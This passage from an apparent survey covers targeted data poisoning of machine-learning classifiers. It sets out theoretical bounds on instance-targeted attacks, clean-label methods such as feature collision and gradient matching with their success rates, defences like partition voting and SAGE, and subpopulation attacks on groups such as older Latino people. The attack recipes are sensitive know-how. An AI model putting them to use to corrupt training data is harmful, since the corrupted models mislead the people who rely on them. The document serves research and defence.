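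The attacker then alters 60 labels, or 0.6% of the data. If he spread these changes evenly, no kind would lose more than one vote and the filter would behave as before. But if he alters 60 of the 100 examples of one kind, they outvote the other 40, and the filter gets every message of that kind wrong. He can do this to any kind he picks. The overall error rises by only one percentage point, since the labels of the other 99 kinds are unchanged. To make the filter get every kind wrong, he would have to alter 51 labels in each, or 5,100 in total, which is more than half the data.

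Poisoning 0.6% of the training data causes one percentage point of error, which is within the limits that Kearns and Li proved for attackers who don't know the test input. But the adversarial risk, the share of inputs on which the attacker could have succeeded, is 100%, because he could have flipped the predictions for whichever kind of input the target belonged to.

### The game with a known target

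Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, turned this kind of attack into a formal game, which later papers adopted:

1. Nature draws a training set S of n examples, and separately a target input x with its true label y, from the same distribution.
2. The attacker sees S, x and y, and replaces at most ηn of the training examples. Call the result S′.
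3. The learning algorithm L trains on S′ without knowing the target. The attacker wins if the resulting classifier mislabels x.

In this notation,

adversarial risk = P[there is an S′ within ηn replacements of S such that L(S′)(x) ≠ y].

An attacker can succeed because the classifier would have been wrong anyway, or because some poison changes its prediction. Hanneke and colleagues therefore split the risk into two parts: the ordinary error rate and the share of inputs whose prediction the attacker can change. The risk is at least as large as either part and at most their sum. A good learner needs both to be small, since poison can't change the predictions of a filter that marks everything as spam, but such a filter is useless.

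Whether learning is still possible depends first on how the attacker's budget grows with the data. Gao and colleagues proved that it is possible if the number of examples he can replace grows more slowly than the training set, so that η shrinks towards zero. Suppose he can alter √n labels in the filter with 100 kinds. When n is 10,000, he can alter 100 labels, enough to relabel a whole kind. When n is a million, he can alter 1,000 labels, but each kind has 10,000 examples, and changing a tenth of them doesn't change the vote. If he instead always controls 0.6% of the data, collecting more doesn't help. At a million examples, he can alter 6,000 of the target kind's 10,000, and the adversarial risk is still 100%.

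### Flexible models are easier to attack at one point

For budgets that do not shrink, Hanneke and colleagues found that the lowest adversarial risk any learning algorithm can guarantee is of order dη. Here d is the VC dimension of the class of models, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines on a sheet of paper have d = 3, because they can split some sets of three points in all eight ways but cannot split any four points in all sixteen. The filter with 100 kinds has d = 100, because each kind can get either label regardless of the others' labels. The result assumes that some model in the class makes no errors on genuine data and that the attacker can replace at least one example.

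The proof that no algorithm does better uses kinds of input that are rare enough for the attacker to relabel every training example of one kind. For example, with η = 1%, 10,000 training examples and d = 21, one common kind makes up 90% of the inputs and each of 20 rare kinds makes up 0.5%. Each rare kind appears about 50 times in training. The attacker can replace 100 examples, so he can give every example of the target's kind whatever label he likes. If a coin toss decides the true label of each rare kind, the other kinds offer no clue, and the learner can only guess. The attacker can do this to any rare kind. Together the rare kinds make up 10% of all inputs, and the learner gets at least about half of these wrong when they are targeted. Without knowing the target, the attacker could relabel only two rare kinds at once, or 1% of the inputs.

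The formula describes how the risk grows but is a poor guide to its actual size. It concerns the worst data for a given class of models, and Hanneke and colleagues note a large gap between the constants in their upper and lower bounds. It also becomes uninformative at low poisoning rates. A linear classifier that takes 300 word counts as input has d = 301, so at η = 1% the product dη is about 3, which guarantees nothing because a risk cannot exceed 1. For neural networks d is usually far larger, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Gao and colleagues tested four types of model and found many of them vulnerable, especially state-of-the-art neural networks. They also observed that methods with high ordinary accuracy might be more vulnerable to these attacks.

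### When no model is perfect

Real labels are noisy. Two users may disagree about whether the same message is spam, so even the best model makes some errors. Learners are therefore judged by their excess error, which is the adversarial risk minus the error of the best model in the class. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that the lowest excess error any learner can guarantee is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. This is much worse for the defender than dη. If dη is 0.0001, √(dη) is 0.01, a hundred times as large.

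The proof that no learner can beat this rate starts from a coin game that Hanneke and colleagues introduced. Suppose each message of a single kind is spam with probability p, independently of the others. A learner given p would always predict the more common label and be wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). A real learner has to estimate p from the training labels. Let F(p) be the probability that it predicts "spam" after training on clean data.

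Suppose η is 1%, so √η is 10%. If p is 40%, a good learner should nearly always predict "legitimate", so F should be close to 0. If p is 60%, F should be close to 1. (A learner for which this isn't roughly true already has an excess error of order √η without any poison.) F therefore rises by almost 1 as p goes from 40% to 60%. If we divide that range into ten steps of two percentage points, F must rise by about a tenth or more across at least one of them.

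Suppose the true p lies in the middle of that step. By altering about 1% of the labels, the attacker can make the data look exactly as if p were one point lower or one point higher. He makes p look lower when the target is spam and higher when the target is legitimate. The learner then answers "spam" about ten percentage points less often for a spam target than for a legitimate one, and its error exceeds the best possible by at least about five points.

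With d kinds of message, each kind has only n/d of the examples, so the same budget covers a share dη of the target's kind, and the excess error rises from √η to √(dη). Chornomaz and colleagues drew each kind's p at random so that the learner could not pick up clues about one kind from the others. They also showed that collecting more data does not solve the defender's problem, because for any learner there is a fixed source of data on which the excess error returns to this level at infinitely many training set sizes.

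Here too the constants are loose. The paper's upper bound is 36√(dη) × log(e/(dη)), which is below 100% only when dη is below about four millionths. The lower bound is √(dη)/36.

### Learners that make random choices

A learner must make some of its choices at random to reach that rate. Barreno and colleagues proposed a partly random boundary in 2006. They assumed that the attacker would get imperfect feedback about the boundary's location and so would have to do more work to push it past his target. They called their defences speculative, warned that randomness would also raise the error on ordinary inputs, and left open how much randomness to use.

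Sixteen years later, Hanneke and colleagues proved that a learner without randomness can fail almost completely when labels are noisy. In the coin game, such a learner must answer "legitimate" when all the training labels are legitimate and "spam" when all are spam, or it fails even without an attack. The probability that it answers "spam" therefore moves continuously from 0 to 1 as p does, and equals one half at some value of p. A theorem about random sequences shows that, at that value, nearly every training set is only a few changes from one that produces the opposite answer. With 10,000 examples, an attacker who can alter 315 labels, about 3%, can get the answer he wants with probability 99.99%. With a million examples, he needs to alter less than 0.4% of the labels.

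For a learner that takes a majority vote, the critical value of p is one half, where even the best predictor is wrong half the time. The attack therefore raises the error rate from 50% to nearly 100%, which does less damage than ruining an accurate filter. But with roughly ten more percentage points of budget, an attacker can force the same failure where the best model is wrong at most 40% of the time.

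This attack requires p to be exactly at the point where the learner's answer changes, and a learner can avoid having a fixed point. Suppose it marks a kind as spam if the share of spam labels is above a cutoff drawn at random between 40% and 60% each time it trains. An attacker with a 1% budget can move the share by one point, say from 50% to 49%. This changes the answer only if the cutoff lies between those two numbers, a chance of 1 in 20. The random cutoff also causes extra mistakes on borderline kinds. If 55% of a kind is spam, the cutoff is above 55% a quarter of the time, and the learner then gives the less common label. A wider range of cutoffs makes the attack less likely to work but adds more of these mistakes, and the best compromise is a width of about √η.

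The general algorithm of Chornomaz and colleagues picks a whole model at random, with probability proportional to exp(−t × the model's error rate on the training data), where t is a positive number the defender sets. Accurate models are the most likely to be picked, but altering a few examples changes the probabilities only slightly. The method comes from differential privacy, a field that studies how to keep a computation's output from depending much on any one person's data.

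This protection remains even if the attacker can see the random choice. If he wants a spam message to get through, he will lower the share of spam labels as far as his budget allows, whatever the cutoff is. If he sees the cutoff, he can predict whether the attack will work, but he can't improve it. Chornomaz and colleagues proved more generally that for every learner with some guarantee against attackers who cannot see its random choices, there is another with the same guarantee against attackers who can.

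At least in this game, the defender therefore does not need the uncertainty that the 2006 proposal relied on. But the game fixes the source of the data before the learner makes its random choice, and it draws the target at random. A real attacker may have more freedom. If a filter kept the same cutoff for months, the attacker could look for a kind of message that lay close to it.

### Pushing a rigid boundary

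Poison aimed at one kind of message does not affect the other 99 because the filter classifies each kind separately. Barreno and colleagues analysed a detector at the opposite extreme, whose boundary can only move as a whole. It treats each network event as a point and accepts as normal everything inside a sphere of fixed radius, centred on the average of the training data. When the detector retrains, it adds only events it has already accepted. The attacker wants it to accept one particular intrusion that lies outside the sphere.

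His best strategy is to add points on the edge of the sphere, on the line from its centre to the intrusion, and to follow the edge as it moves. When the detector has m training points, one more point on the edge moves the average by about 1/m of a radius. Each step is smaller than the last, because the attacker's earlier points weigh the average down too. If the detector starts with N points and he adds M, the steps add up to at most log((N + M)/N) radii. To shift the sphere by D radii he therefore needs

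M ≥ N(e^D − 1).

Poison then makes up at least 1 − e^(−D) of the training data. The table gives the numbers for a detector that starts with 1,000 points. The last column is for events described by two measurements, so the sphere is a circle.

| Shift in radii | Attack points needed | Poison as a share of the training data | Part of the old circle now outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 105 | 9.5% | 6% |
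| 0.5 | about 650 | 39% | 31% |
| 1 | about 1,720 | 63% | 61% |
| 2 | about 6,390 | 86% | 100% |

These numbers apply to conditions that favour the attacker. He knows everything about the detector, and no genuine events arrive while he works. In practice, genuine events would keep pulling the average back. Even with these advantages, he needs far more poison than he would against the filter with 100 kinds, unless the intrusion already lies close to the edge.

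The attacker also does far more collateral damage. To let in one intrusion, he has to let in everything around it, and the detector starts to reject events on the far side that it used to accept. The share of real traffic affected may be smaller than the share of the area, since normal events may cluster near the centre, but a shift of half a radius or more would be hard to miss. A more flexible model would let the attacker bend the boundary around his target, so the attack would need less poison and be less conspicuous.

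### Certificates from a vote

A defender can sometimes prove that an attack of a given size did not change a prediction. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this by splitting the training set into separate parts, training one model on each part, and letting the models vote. Each example that the attacker inserts or deletes affects only one part, so it can change only one vote.

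Suppose 80 of 101 models classify a message as legitimate and 21 classify it as spam. Even if an attacker flips 29 of the 80 votes, "legitimate" still wins by 51 to 50, so the defender has a certificate that inserting or deleting up to 29 training examples could not change this verdict. The defender doesn't need to know how the models work or which attack to expect. The training data doesn't have to be clean either, because the certificate covers deletions as well as insertions. If up to 29 of the training examples are inserted poison, training without them would have given the same verdict.

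Levine and Feizi tested the method on two standard collections of images. On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, they certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images, or about 0.8% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training photographs of animals and vehicles, they could certify that share against only nine inserted images, or about 0.02%.

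One reason is that each model sees only a fraction of the data. Splitting the data into more parts means the attacker must change more votes, but it also leaves each model with less training data, so the models make more errors and disagree more often. Harder images need more data per model. The same trade-off underlies the dη result. To withstand a budget of η, Hanneke and colleagues use parts of about 1/(7η) examples. With 10,000 examples and η = 1%, that gives about 700 models trained on 14 examples each. The attacker can change at most 100 of the 700 votes, but 14 examples are enough only for a very simple class of models.

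A certificate of this kind shows that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. The 2022 paper *Robustly-Reliable Learners Under Poisoning Attacks* studies a stronger guarantee, that the label is correct as long as the attacker stays within a stated budget.

### Bounds for one input at a time

Partition and vote replaces the defender's model with a committee of models. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied a single linear classifier and asked how many training labels an attacker would have to flip to make it give a particular input the label he wants. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, so probably no algorithm can solve it exactly and quickly on every large dataset. They therefore calculated lower and upper bounds on the number of flips.

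The upper bound on the number of label flips needed comes from finding a linear classifier that gives the input the wanted label and counting the training labels it disagrees with. Flipping exactly those labels would make the classifier fit the data perfectly. The lower bound comes from dividing the training set into small parts, finding the exact minimum for each part and adding up the results. The total can't exceed the true minimum, because any set of flips that works for the whole dataset also works for every part.

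They ran the method on 15 datasets with between 1,335 and 80,136 training examples. The table shows results for six of them, averaged over the test inputs. The last column shows how often an ordinarily trained classifier predicted the wanted label after they flipped the labels counted in the upper bound.

| Task | Training examples | Upper bound | Lower bound | Wanted label after the flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
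| Handwritten digits, 0 or 4 | 1,404 | 11 (0.8%) | 0.03 | 17% |
| Letters, D or O | 1,335 | 38 (2.9%) | 0.7 | 55% |
| Income from census data | 80,136 | 2,542 (3.2%) | 87 | 33% |
| Pullover or shirt | 10,800 | 1,390 (13%) | 0.01 | 98% |
| Sentiment of tweets, from word counts | 18,000 | 4,256 (24%) | 7.7 | 100% |
| Loan decisions | 11,200 | 3,548 (32%) | 111 | 93% |

In one case, flipping two of the digit labels made possible a linear classifier that classifies a particular 0 as a 4. But training need not produce that classifier, and on the digits it usually did not produce the ones Gupta and colleagues were aiming for. Across the 15 datasets, the flips succeeded least often where the upper bounds were lowest. The lowest upper bounds in the table therefore show that an attack with so few flips is conceivable without showing that it works, while the higher ones are closer to a measurement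 of how many flips an attack takes. The lower bounds are even less reassuring for a defender, because on 11 of the 15 datasets they average below one flipped label, which rules out almost nothing. They can still be useful for individual inputs, since 5% of the inputs in the census data had a lower bound above 500.

Sosnin and colleagues close the gap between the two bounds by writing the whole training run, the attacker's possible changes and the final test as a single optimisation problem. Its solution gives the worst possible attack and guarantees that no other attack can do more damage. The guarantee covers one training run, with a fixed starting point and a fixed order of examples.

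They could solve the problem only for very small cases, with single linear layers trained on 80 to 320 examples. On one dataset of 100 training points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. With six or more flips, the method still gave a valid but looser guarantee. Their experiments measured damage to overall accuracy or to the training process. They explain how to adapt the method to a single chosen input, but did not run that version.

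## What an attacker must know and do to misclassify one chosen input

An attacker who controls the labels of his training examples can change one prediction just by adding a copy of the target with the wrong label. A flexible model that fits all its training data will then give the target that label. The attack is harder if somebody else checks the labels. A picture of a frog then enters the training set labelled as a frog, and the attacker has to use correctly labelled frogs to make the model classify one particular airplane as a frog. This is called a clean-label attack.

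The focused attack on SpamBayes was an early example, since the victim correctly labeled the attacker's messages as spam before training on them. The attacker only had to guess which words the target email would contain, because SpamBayes counts each word separately. A neural network instead turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, through many layers, and its last layer draws a straight boundary between the classes in the space of those features. The attacker has to work out which training images to change, and how, so that the target ends up on the other side of that boundary.

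### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a tool from statistics that estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Let L be the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on an example. Giving slightly more weight to a training example z changes the loss on a target t in proportion to

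−∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The gradients ∇L(t) and ∇L(z) show how each example's loss depends on the model's parameters. The matrix H describes how sharply the loss over the whole training set rises when the parameters move in each direction. A training example therefore has a large influence on the target if both losses depend on the same parameters and few other examples constrain those parameters. A related formula shows which small changes to a training image would most raise the target's loss.

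Koh and Liang attacked a network that classified images as dogs or fish. Its features had been learned from other pictures, and only its last layer was retrained, on 1,800 images. This practice, called transfer learning, is common because it requires less data and computing time. The network classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. By altering one training image, with a new alteration for each target, they flipped the prediction on 57% of the 591. With two altered images they flipped 77%, and with ten they flipped all but one.

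The attacker in this experiment knew the network and the whole training set, and retrained the model after every adjustment. The changes to the training images were smaller than the rounding in an 8-bit image file, so saving the images would presumably have erased them. The experiment shows how sensitive a prediction can be to a few training examples, but an outsider could hardly have carried out the attack.

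### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, described an attacker who knows the network and its parameters but not the training data. This is a reasonable assumption for transfer learning, because many victims start from the same public networks. The attacker takes a base image b, for example a dog, and looks for an image x that minimises

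‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where f(x) stands for the features of x, t is the target, and β is a weight. The first term gives x nearly the same features as the target, and the second keeps it looking like the dog. A person labels it "dog". When the last layer retrains, it moves the boundary to put x on the dog side, and the target usually ends up there too.

On the same dogs-and-fish task, one poisoned image per target was enough to make the model misclassify all 1,099 targets. Overall accuracy, initially 99.5%, fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points and never by more than 0.4. But the task made the attack easier, because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training images (1,801) and so could fit every image, including the poison.

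When the victim retrained all the layers, a single poisoned image failed. The early layers learned to distinguish it from the target, and the poisoned image's features moved back among those of its own class. Shafahi and colleagues then used 50 different base images and blended a faint copy of the target into each, so that the network could not easily separate them from the target. With birds as targets and dogs as bases, the attack worked about 60% of the time. With airplanes as targets and frogs as bases, it worked on 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and on 70% of those the network had been least sure about, though an attacker who cares about one particular image cannot switch to an easier one.

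### Surrounding the target

Two images with the same features in one network may have different features in another, so feature collision tends to fail against an unfamiliar network. Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, tried to solve this by placing several poisoned images around the target in feature space. If a straight boundary has all the poisoned images on one side, every point between them, including the target, is on that side too. The attacker trains substitute networks and looks for poisoned images that surround the target in all of them.

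Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, noticed that the target tended to be near the edge of the surrounded region, where a small difference in the victim's network could put it outside. Their version places the target in the middle by making the average of the poisoned images' features match the target's. It also takes far less computing time.

The attacker used 18 substitute networks trained on the same images as the victim's feature extractor. The victim then adapted the network to a new set of 500 images, five or ten of them poisoned. The attacker wanted the network to classify one particular image of a frog as a ship. This worked 42.5% of the time with five poisoned images and 57.8% with ten. The network's overall accuracy was 91.8% with five and 91.6% with ten.

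### Gradient matching

All the attacks so far relied on a network that had already learned its features. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first clean-label success against networks that the victim trained from scratch. It simulated short stretches of the victim's training to estimate how a change to the poison would affect the target. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, estimated that one such attack took as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data, and they replaced the simulation with gradient matching.

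A network learns by repeatedly changing its parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. Let g be the gradient of the loss for the target with the attacker's label, and h the gradient for the poisoned images with their correct labels. A training step of size α based on h changes the target's loss by about

−α (g · h).

If g and h point in similar directions, the product g · h is positive, and each step that helps the network learn the poisoned images also moves it towards the wrong label for the target. The attacker alters the images to bring the two directions as close together as possible while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. He does this for one trained network and relies on the effect carrying over to the parameters of the victim's network. Geiping and colleagues found that it did in their test, where training on clean images pushed the network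 away from the wrong label, while training on poisoned ones kept pushing it towards that label.

The attack worked on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and took less than four hours on a graphics processor. The table compares the main experiments.

| Attack | What the victim trained | Altered training images | Success rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Last layer, dogs and fish | 1 of 1,800 | 57% | Not reported |
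| Influence functions | Last layer, dogs and fish | 10 of 1,800 | Over 99% | Not reported |
| Feature collision | Last layer, dogs and fish | 1 of 1,801 | 100% | Down 0.2 points |
| Feature collision with faint copies of the target | All layers of an already trained network, CIFAR-10 | 50 | About 60% | No noticeable drop |
| Bullseye Polytope | An already trained network, CIFAR-10 | 5 of 500 | 42.5% | Hardly any change |
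| Gradient matching | Whole network from scratch, CIFAR-10 | 500 of 50,000 | 90% | No noticeable drop |
| Gradient matching | Whole network from scratch, ImageNet | 0.05% of the images | 80% | No noticeable drop |

None of these methods includes a term that protects the other inputs. The model still works on those inputs, probably because the attacker alters few images and they still have correct labels. Keeping the damage narrow therefore takes little extra effort in these experiments, and most of the effort goes into making the poison work at all.

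### What has to go right

The attacker has to prepare his poison before the victim trains, so he must predict how that training will go. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) proposed a framework for describing how much an attacker knows about the victim's features, learning algorithm and training examples, and which features he can change. They also measured harm to other inputs. Their targeted attack, StingRay, worked on four classification tasks with three kinds of classifier. Shafahi and colleagues objected that StingRay needed poison to make up at least an eighth of every training batch, which an outsider could rarely arrange.

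Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) ran competing attacks through the same tests in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* They found that success depended heavily on the test conditions and that existing methods might not work in realistic settings. One method, feature collision, had earlier succeeded in all 1,099 attempts on images of dogs and fish. In one of the shared tests, the victim trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. Feature collision never succeeded there against ResNet-18, a common network, and succeeded 1% and 3% of the time against two others, according to figures that Geiping and colleagues give for 100 attempts per network.

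Gradient matching did much better in this test, but its success also depended on the victim's architecture (the arrangement of its layers). Poison made with a ResNet-18 worked 45% of the time on other ResNet-18s, 36% on a fairly similar architecture and 8% on a dissimilar one, VGG11. When the attacker included VGG11 among his substitute networks, the success rate on VGG11 rose to 35%. He can therefore prepare for several architectures at once, as long as he guesses the right ones.

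Results also varied by dataset. Aghakhani and colleagues report that Bullseye Polytope succeeded less than 3% of the time in the CIFAR-10 test but 44% of the time on TinyImageNet, a larger dataset, where it beat gradient matching by 12 percentage points.

Routine training steps can also make an attack fail. Victims often shift, crop or mirror their images at random to give the network more varied examples. Gradient matching succeeded every time when the victim skipped this step, but only 32.5% of the time when the victim included it and the attacker had not planned for it. Planning for it raised the success rate to 91%. Each figure is an average over networks with new random starting parameters, which the attacker cannot know.

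Attacks also succeed less often when the attacker doesn't know the training data. Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell to between 20% and 25% when its substitute networks were trained on entirely different images from the victim's. Geiping and colleagues also tested Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model without revealing how. They altered images more visibly than in their other ImageNet tests, but the attacker's label was the top prediction in only one run out of five. It was among the top five predictions every time.

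Finally, the attacker usually needs to know the exact target image. Geiping and colleagues describe a smuggler who wants a luggage scanner to pass his bag. He can photograph the bag beforehand, but he cannot know what picture the scanner will take. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this problem with photographs of cars on a turntable. When the victim retrained only the last layer, poison made from one view of a car worked on about a third of the other views, and poison made from five views worked on about half. When the victim retrained all layers, poison made from one view worked on 51%. The rates would probably be lower in practice, since little but the angle changed between the turntable photographs.

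### What defences cost

RONI (Reject On Negative Impact) does little to stop an attack on one chosen input because it measures average harm, as Shafahi and colleagues pointed out in 2018. Levine and Feizi's certificates are also too weak on CIFAR-10, where they cover far fewer altered training images than the 500 that gradient matching alters.

A defender can add noise during training, a method from differential privacy, to limit how much any one example affects the model. Geiping and colleagues found that this stopped most attacks only when the noise was strong. On CIFAR-10, noise strong enough to push the success rate of gradient matching below 15% also lowered the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

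Other defences look for and remove poisoned images. Deep k-NN, for example, discards an image if its label disagrees with those of the nearest images in feature space. Aghakhani and colleagues found that it could stop Bullseye Polytope completely by removing 5% of the training data. Only 1% of the data was poisoned, so four out of five discarded images were clean. Gradient matching is harder to filter out because its poisoned images lie among the clean ones in feature space and do not cluster around the target.

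The defense in *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a small sample of images that an expert has already checked. In the standard CIFAR-10 setting, the sample contains 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisoned ones. SAGE uses features from a separate network to compare every other training image with these 22, and removes those that resemble the poisoned examples more than the clean ones.

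Han and colleagues tested the defence SAGE against three attacks from 2018 to 2020, with 500 poisoned images and 20 attempts for each setting. Without a defence, feature collision succeeded 15–35% of the time, Bullseye Polytope 95–100% and gradient matching 75–100%. These high rates come from favourable conditions, since the first two attackers knew the victim's pretrained network exactly and the third knew its architecture and training procedure. SAGE reduced success to zero for the first two attacks and to at most 5% for gradient matching. On average, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images. It discarded no more than 2% of the training data, while a rival method, EPIC, discarded about 40% when the victim trained from scratch.

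SAGE lowered accuracy by between 0.3 and 5.1 percentage points, with the largest losses against gradient matching. Discarding images is unlikely to explain those losses, because in one of the same tests Deep k-NN removed only about 205 of 50,000 images and accuracy fell just as far. Only 19 of those 205 images were poisoned, yet gradient matching's success rate fell from 75% to 10%. Something other than the removal of poisoned images may have weakened the attack, so the number of poisoned images SAGE found is better evidence that SAGE works than the drop in the attack's success rate.

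The defender also needs a reason to start looking for poisoned images, and then has to find and confirm two of them. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of such images. If 1% of the training set is poisoned and an inspector recognises 14% of the poisoned images he sees, he has to look at about 1,400 random images to find two. An attacker who expected SAGE could make his poisoned images less alike, though this would make them somewhat less effective. Han and colleagues have not yet tested how well that would work.

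### What aiming adds

How much more a targeted attack requires depends on which indiscriminate attack we compare it with. Khan and Abusager's random label flips required no knowledge of the model, but the stealthy indiscriminate attack described by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues already required a good deal of knowledge and calculation. Compared with that stealthy attacker, a clean-label attacker mainly has to know the target in advance and avoid using wrong labels.

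| What the attacker needs | Random label flips | Calculated indiscriminate poison | Clean-label attack on one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | None | None | The exact input, or several views of it, before training |
| Control over labels | Yes | Usually | No |
| Knowledge of the model | None | Its type | The network itself, or good substitutes for it |
| Knowledge of the training data | None | The data or something similar | His own examples, and often the data behind the pretrained network |
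| Calculation | None | Approximates the victim's training | Minutes to hours on a graphics processor |
| Predicting the victim's training | Hardly matters | Matters for the amount of damage | Can decide whether the attack works at all |

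## Poisoning aimed at a group of similar inputs

An attacker who wants a filter to block a bank's mail next month cannot know the exact text of those messages, so he has to poison the filter against a group of similar inputs. This is harder than changing one chosen prediction, because the poisoning has to affect members of the group he has never seen without affecting inputs outside it. The attack fails if the filter lets some of the bank's messages through or starts blocking every other bank's mail too.

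A poisoning attack on a group of similar inputs must also cause errors on members of the group that the attacker has not seen. Jagielski and colleagues mention an earlier attack on photographs of green cars. Its developers tested it only on the photographs they had chosen, so nobody knows whether the model would also have misclassified other green cars.

Jagielski and colleagues, who introduced subpopulation attacks, assumed an attacker who can only add training examples and never sees the victim's training data or the model's parameters. The attacker does have separate data from the same source and, in most of the experiments, knows the model's architecture.

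### Choosing the group

The attacker can define the target group in two ways. FeatureMatch uses annotations. If each face in a collection is labeled with the person's age and race, the group might be everyone over 60 of a certain race. With ClusterMatch, which needs no annotations, the attacker trains a network on his own data, clusters inputs by the features the network computes for them, and targets one of the clusters.

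The attacker takes examples of the group from his own data, gives them all the same wrong label, and adds them to the training set. Jagielski and colleagues measure the amount of poison by a poisoning rate α, the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of genuine group members in the training set. At α = 1 the two numbers are equal, but because the group is small, the poisoned examples may still be well under 1% of all the training data.

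This poison does nothing to protect inputs outside the group, so collateral damage stays low only if the group is distinct enough for the model to learn a wrong label for it without also mislabelling similar inputs. For example, an attacker might want a filter to block all mail sent on Tuesdays but accept Wednesday's. If the filter classifies mail by its wording, no poison could achieve this, because mail is worded much the same on both days.

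In recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users, an attack on a badly chosen group can also affect users outside it. *Spattack* (2025) adapted existing attacks to target a group of users who had interacted with a randomly sampled set of items. As the attacks on this group grew stronger, they also affected other users more.

Poisoning a group also works better if the model's internal representation, and not just the attacker's definition, separates the group from other inputs. On CIFAR-10, Jagielski and colleagues formed 100 clusters from the raw pixels and another 100 from each layer of a small network. The five most damaged groups lost an average of 19 percentage points of accuracy when the clusters were based on pixels, and 33 when they were based on the last layer.

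### Damage inside and outside the group

The table shows how much ClusterMatch at α = 1 raised the error, in percentage points, on test data that the attacker never had. UTKFace contains face photographs from which the model predicts gender, IMDB contains film reviews, and Adult contains census data from which the model predicts income.

| Data and model | Worst group | Average of worst five | Average of worst ten | Collateral damage, worst five |
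|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, large pretrained network | 74 | 62 | 52 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 35 | 33 | 30 | 1.4 |
| UTKFace, all layers retrained | 50 | 39 | 33 | 2.9 |
| UTKFace, last layer retrained | 22 | 13 | 13 | 0.3 |
| IMDB, all layers retrained | 20 | 13 | 8 | 0.5 |
| IMDB, last layers retrained | 5 | 3 | 2 | −0.3 |
| Adult, small network | 38 | 34 | 24 | 1.4 |

The 74-point result took 126 poisoned images, according to the paper's introduction. Its results list an average group size of 144, but that average covers three poisoning rates, and the worst group may differ between them. Either number is less than 0.6% of the 25,000 training images. On UTKFace, 29 poisoned images out of about 7,000 raised the error on one group by 50 points. For comparison, gradient matching altered 500 images to change a single prediction on CIFAR-10, though those images kept their correct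 labels.

The worst cases overstate what an attacker can expect. Jagielski and colleagues picked the most damaged groups after measuring the damage, while a real attacker has to choose a group beforehand. Some groups are also tiny. A group with 29 training images on UTKFace probably has about 25 test images, so its measured error could be off by ten points by chance, and the largest of many such measurements is likely to be too high. The averages over ten groups are more reliable, but they leave out most of the 100 clusters. On IMDB, Jagielski and colleagues tested only a sample of clusters to save time.

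The collateral damage of 1.3 points applies to nearly all inputs, so it adds about 1.3 points to the overall error. The five worst groups on CIFAR-10 each made up about 0.7% of the data, so a 62-point rise in error within one of them adds only 0.4 points. The attack therefore came with about three times as many new errors outside the group as inside it. Some of the errors outside the group may be ordinary variation between training runs, since one of the collateral figures on IMDB is below zero. A defender who compared the new model with its predecessor might still notice the total rise of 1.7 points, but would not learn from it which group was under attack.

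ClusterMatch usually did more damage than FeatureMatch, but the FeatureMatch results show more clearly who could be harmed. With two poisoned examples for every genuine one, the income model's accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. On UTKFace, accuracy for Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60 fell from 100% to 60%.

The attack works less well when the attacker does not know the victim's architecture. When Jagielski and colleagues formed the CIFAR-10 clusters with a different network, the damage to the worst-hit groups dropped to about 16 points. Optimising the poisoned images with influence functions sometimes strengthens the attack. On UTKFace with only the last layer retrained, it raised the average damage to ten groups from 8 to 39 points, but each attack took over five hours. With all layers retrained, a faster version did worse than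 plain label flipping.

### An argument that no defence can work

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a learner cannot defend itself against subpopulation attacks. The argument has four premises:

1. Every input belongs to exactly one group, and the learner can tell which.
2. The learner decides each group's label only from the training examples in that group. Jagielski and colleagues call such a learner "locally dependent".
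3. Within a group, it chooses the label that fits the most examples.
4. The attacker can add more wrongly labelled examples of some group than there are honest ones.

The model then gives inputs in that group the attacker's label, and its predictions for the other groups don't change, as in the spam filter with 100 unrelated kinds of message.

The attack needs the fewest poisoned examples when it targets the smallest group. If n training examples fall into k groups, the smallest has at most n/k of them. Adding an equal number of copies with the opposite label produces a tie, and one more copy gives that label a majority. With 1,000 examples in five groups, about 200 poisoned examples are always enough. If one of the groups makes up only 1% of the population, it will have around ten examples, and 20 poisoned ones will nearly always be enough. Small groups may also be easier targets outside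 the laboratory. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) suggests that attackers may find it easier to saturate a language that has little online text.

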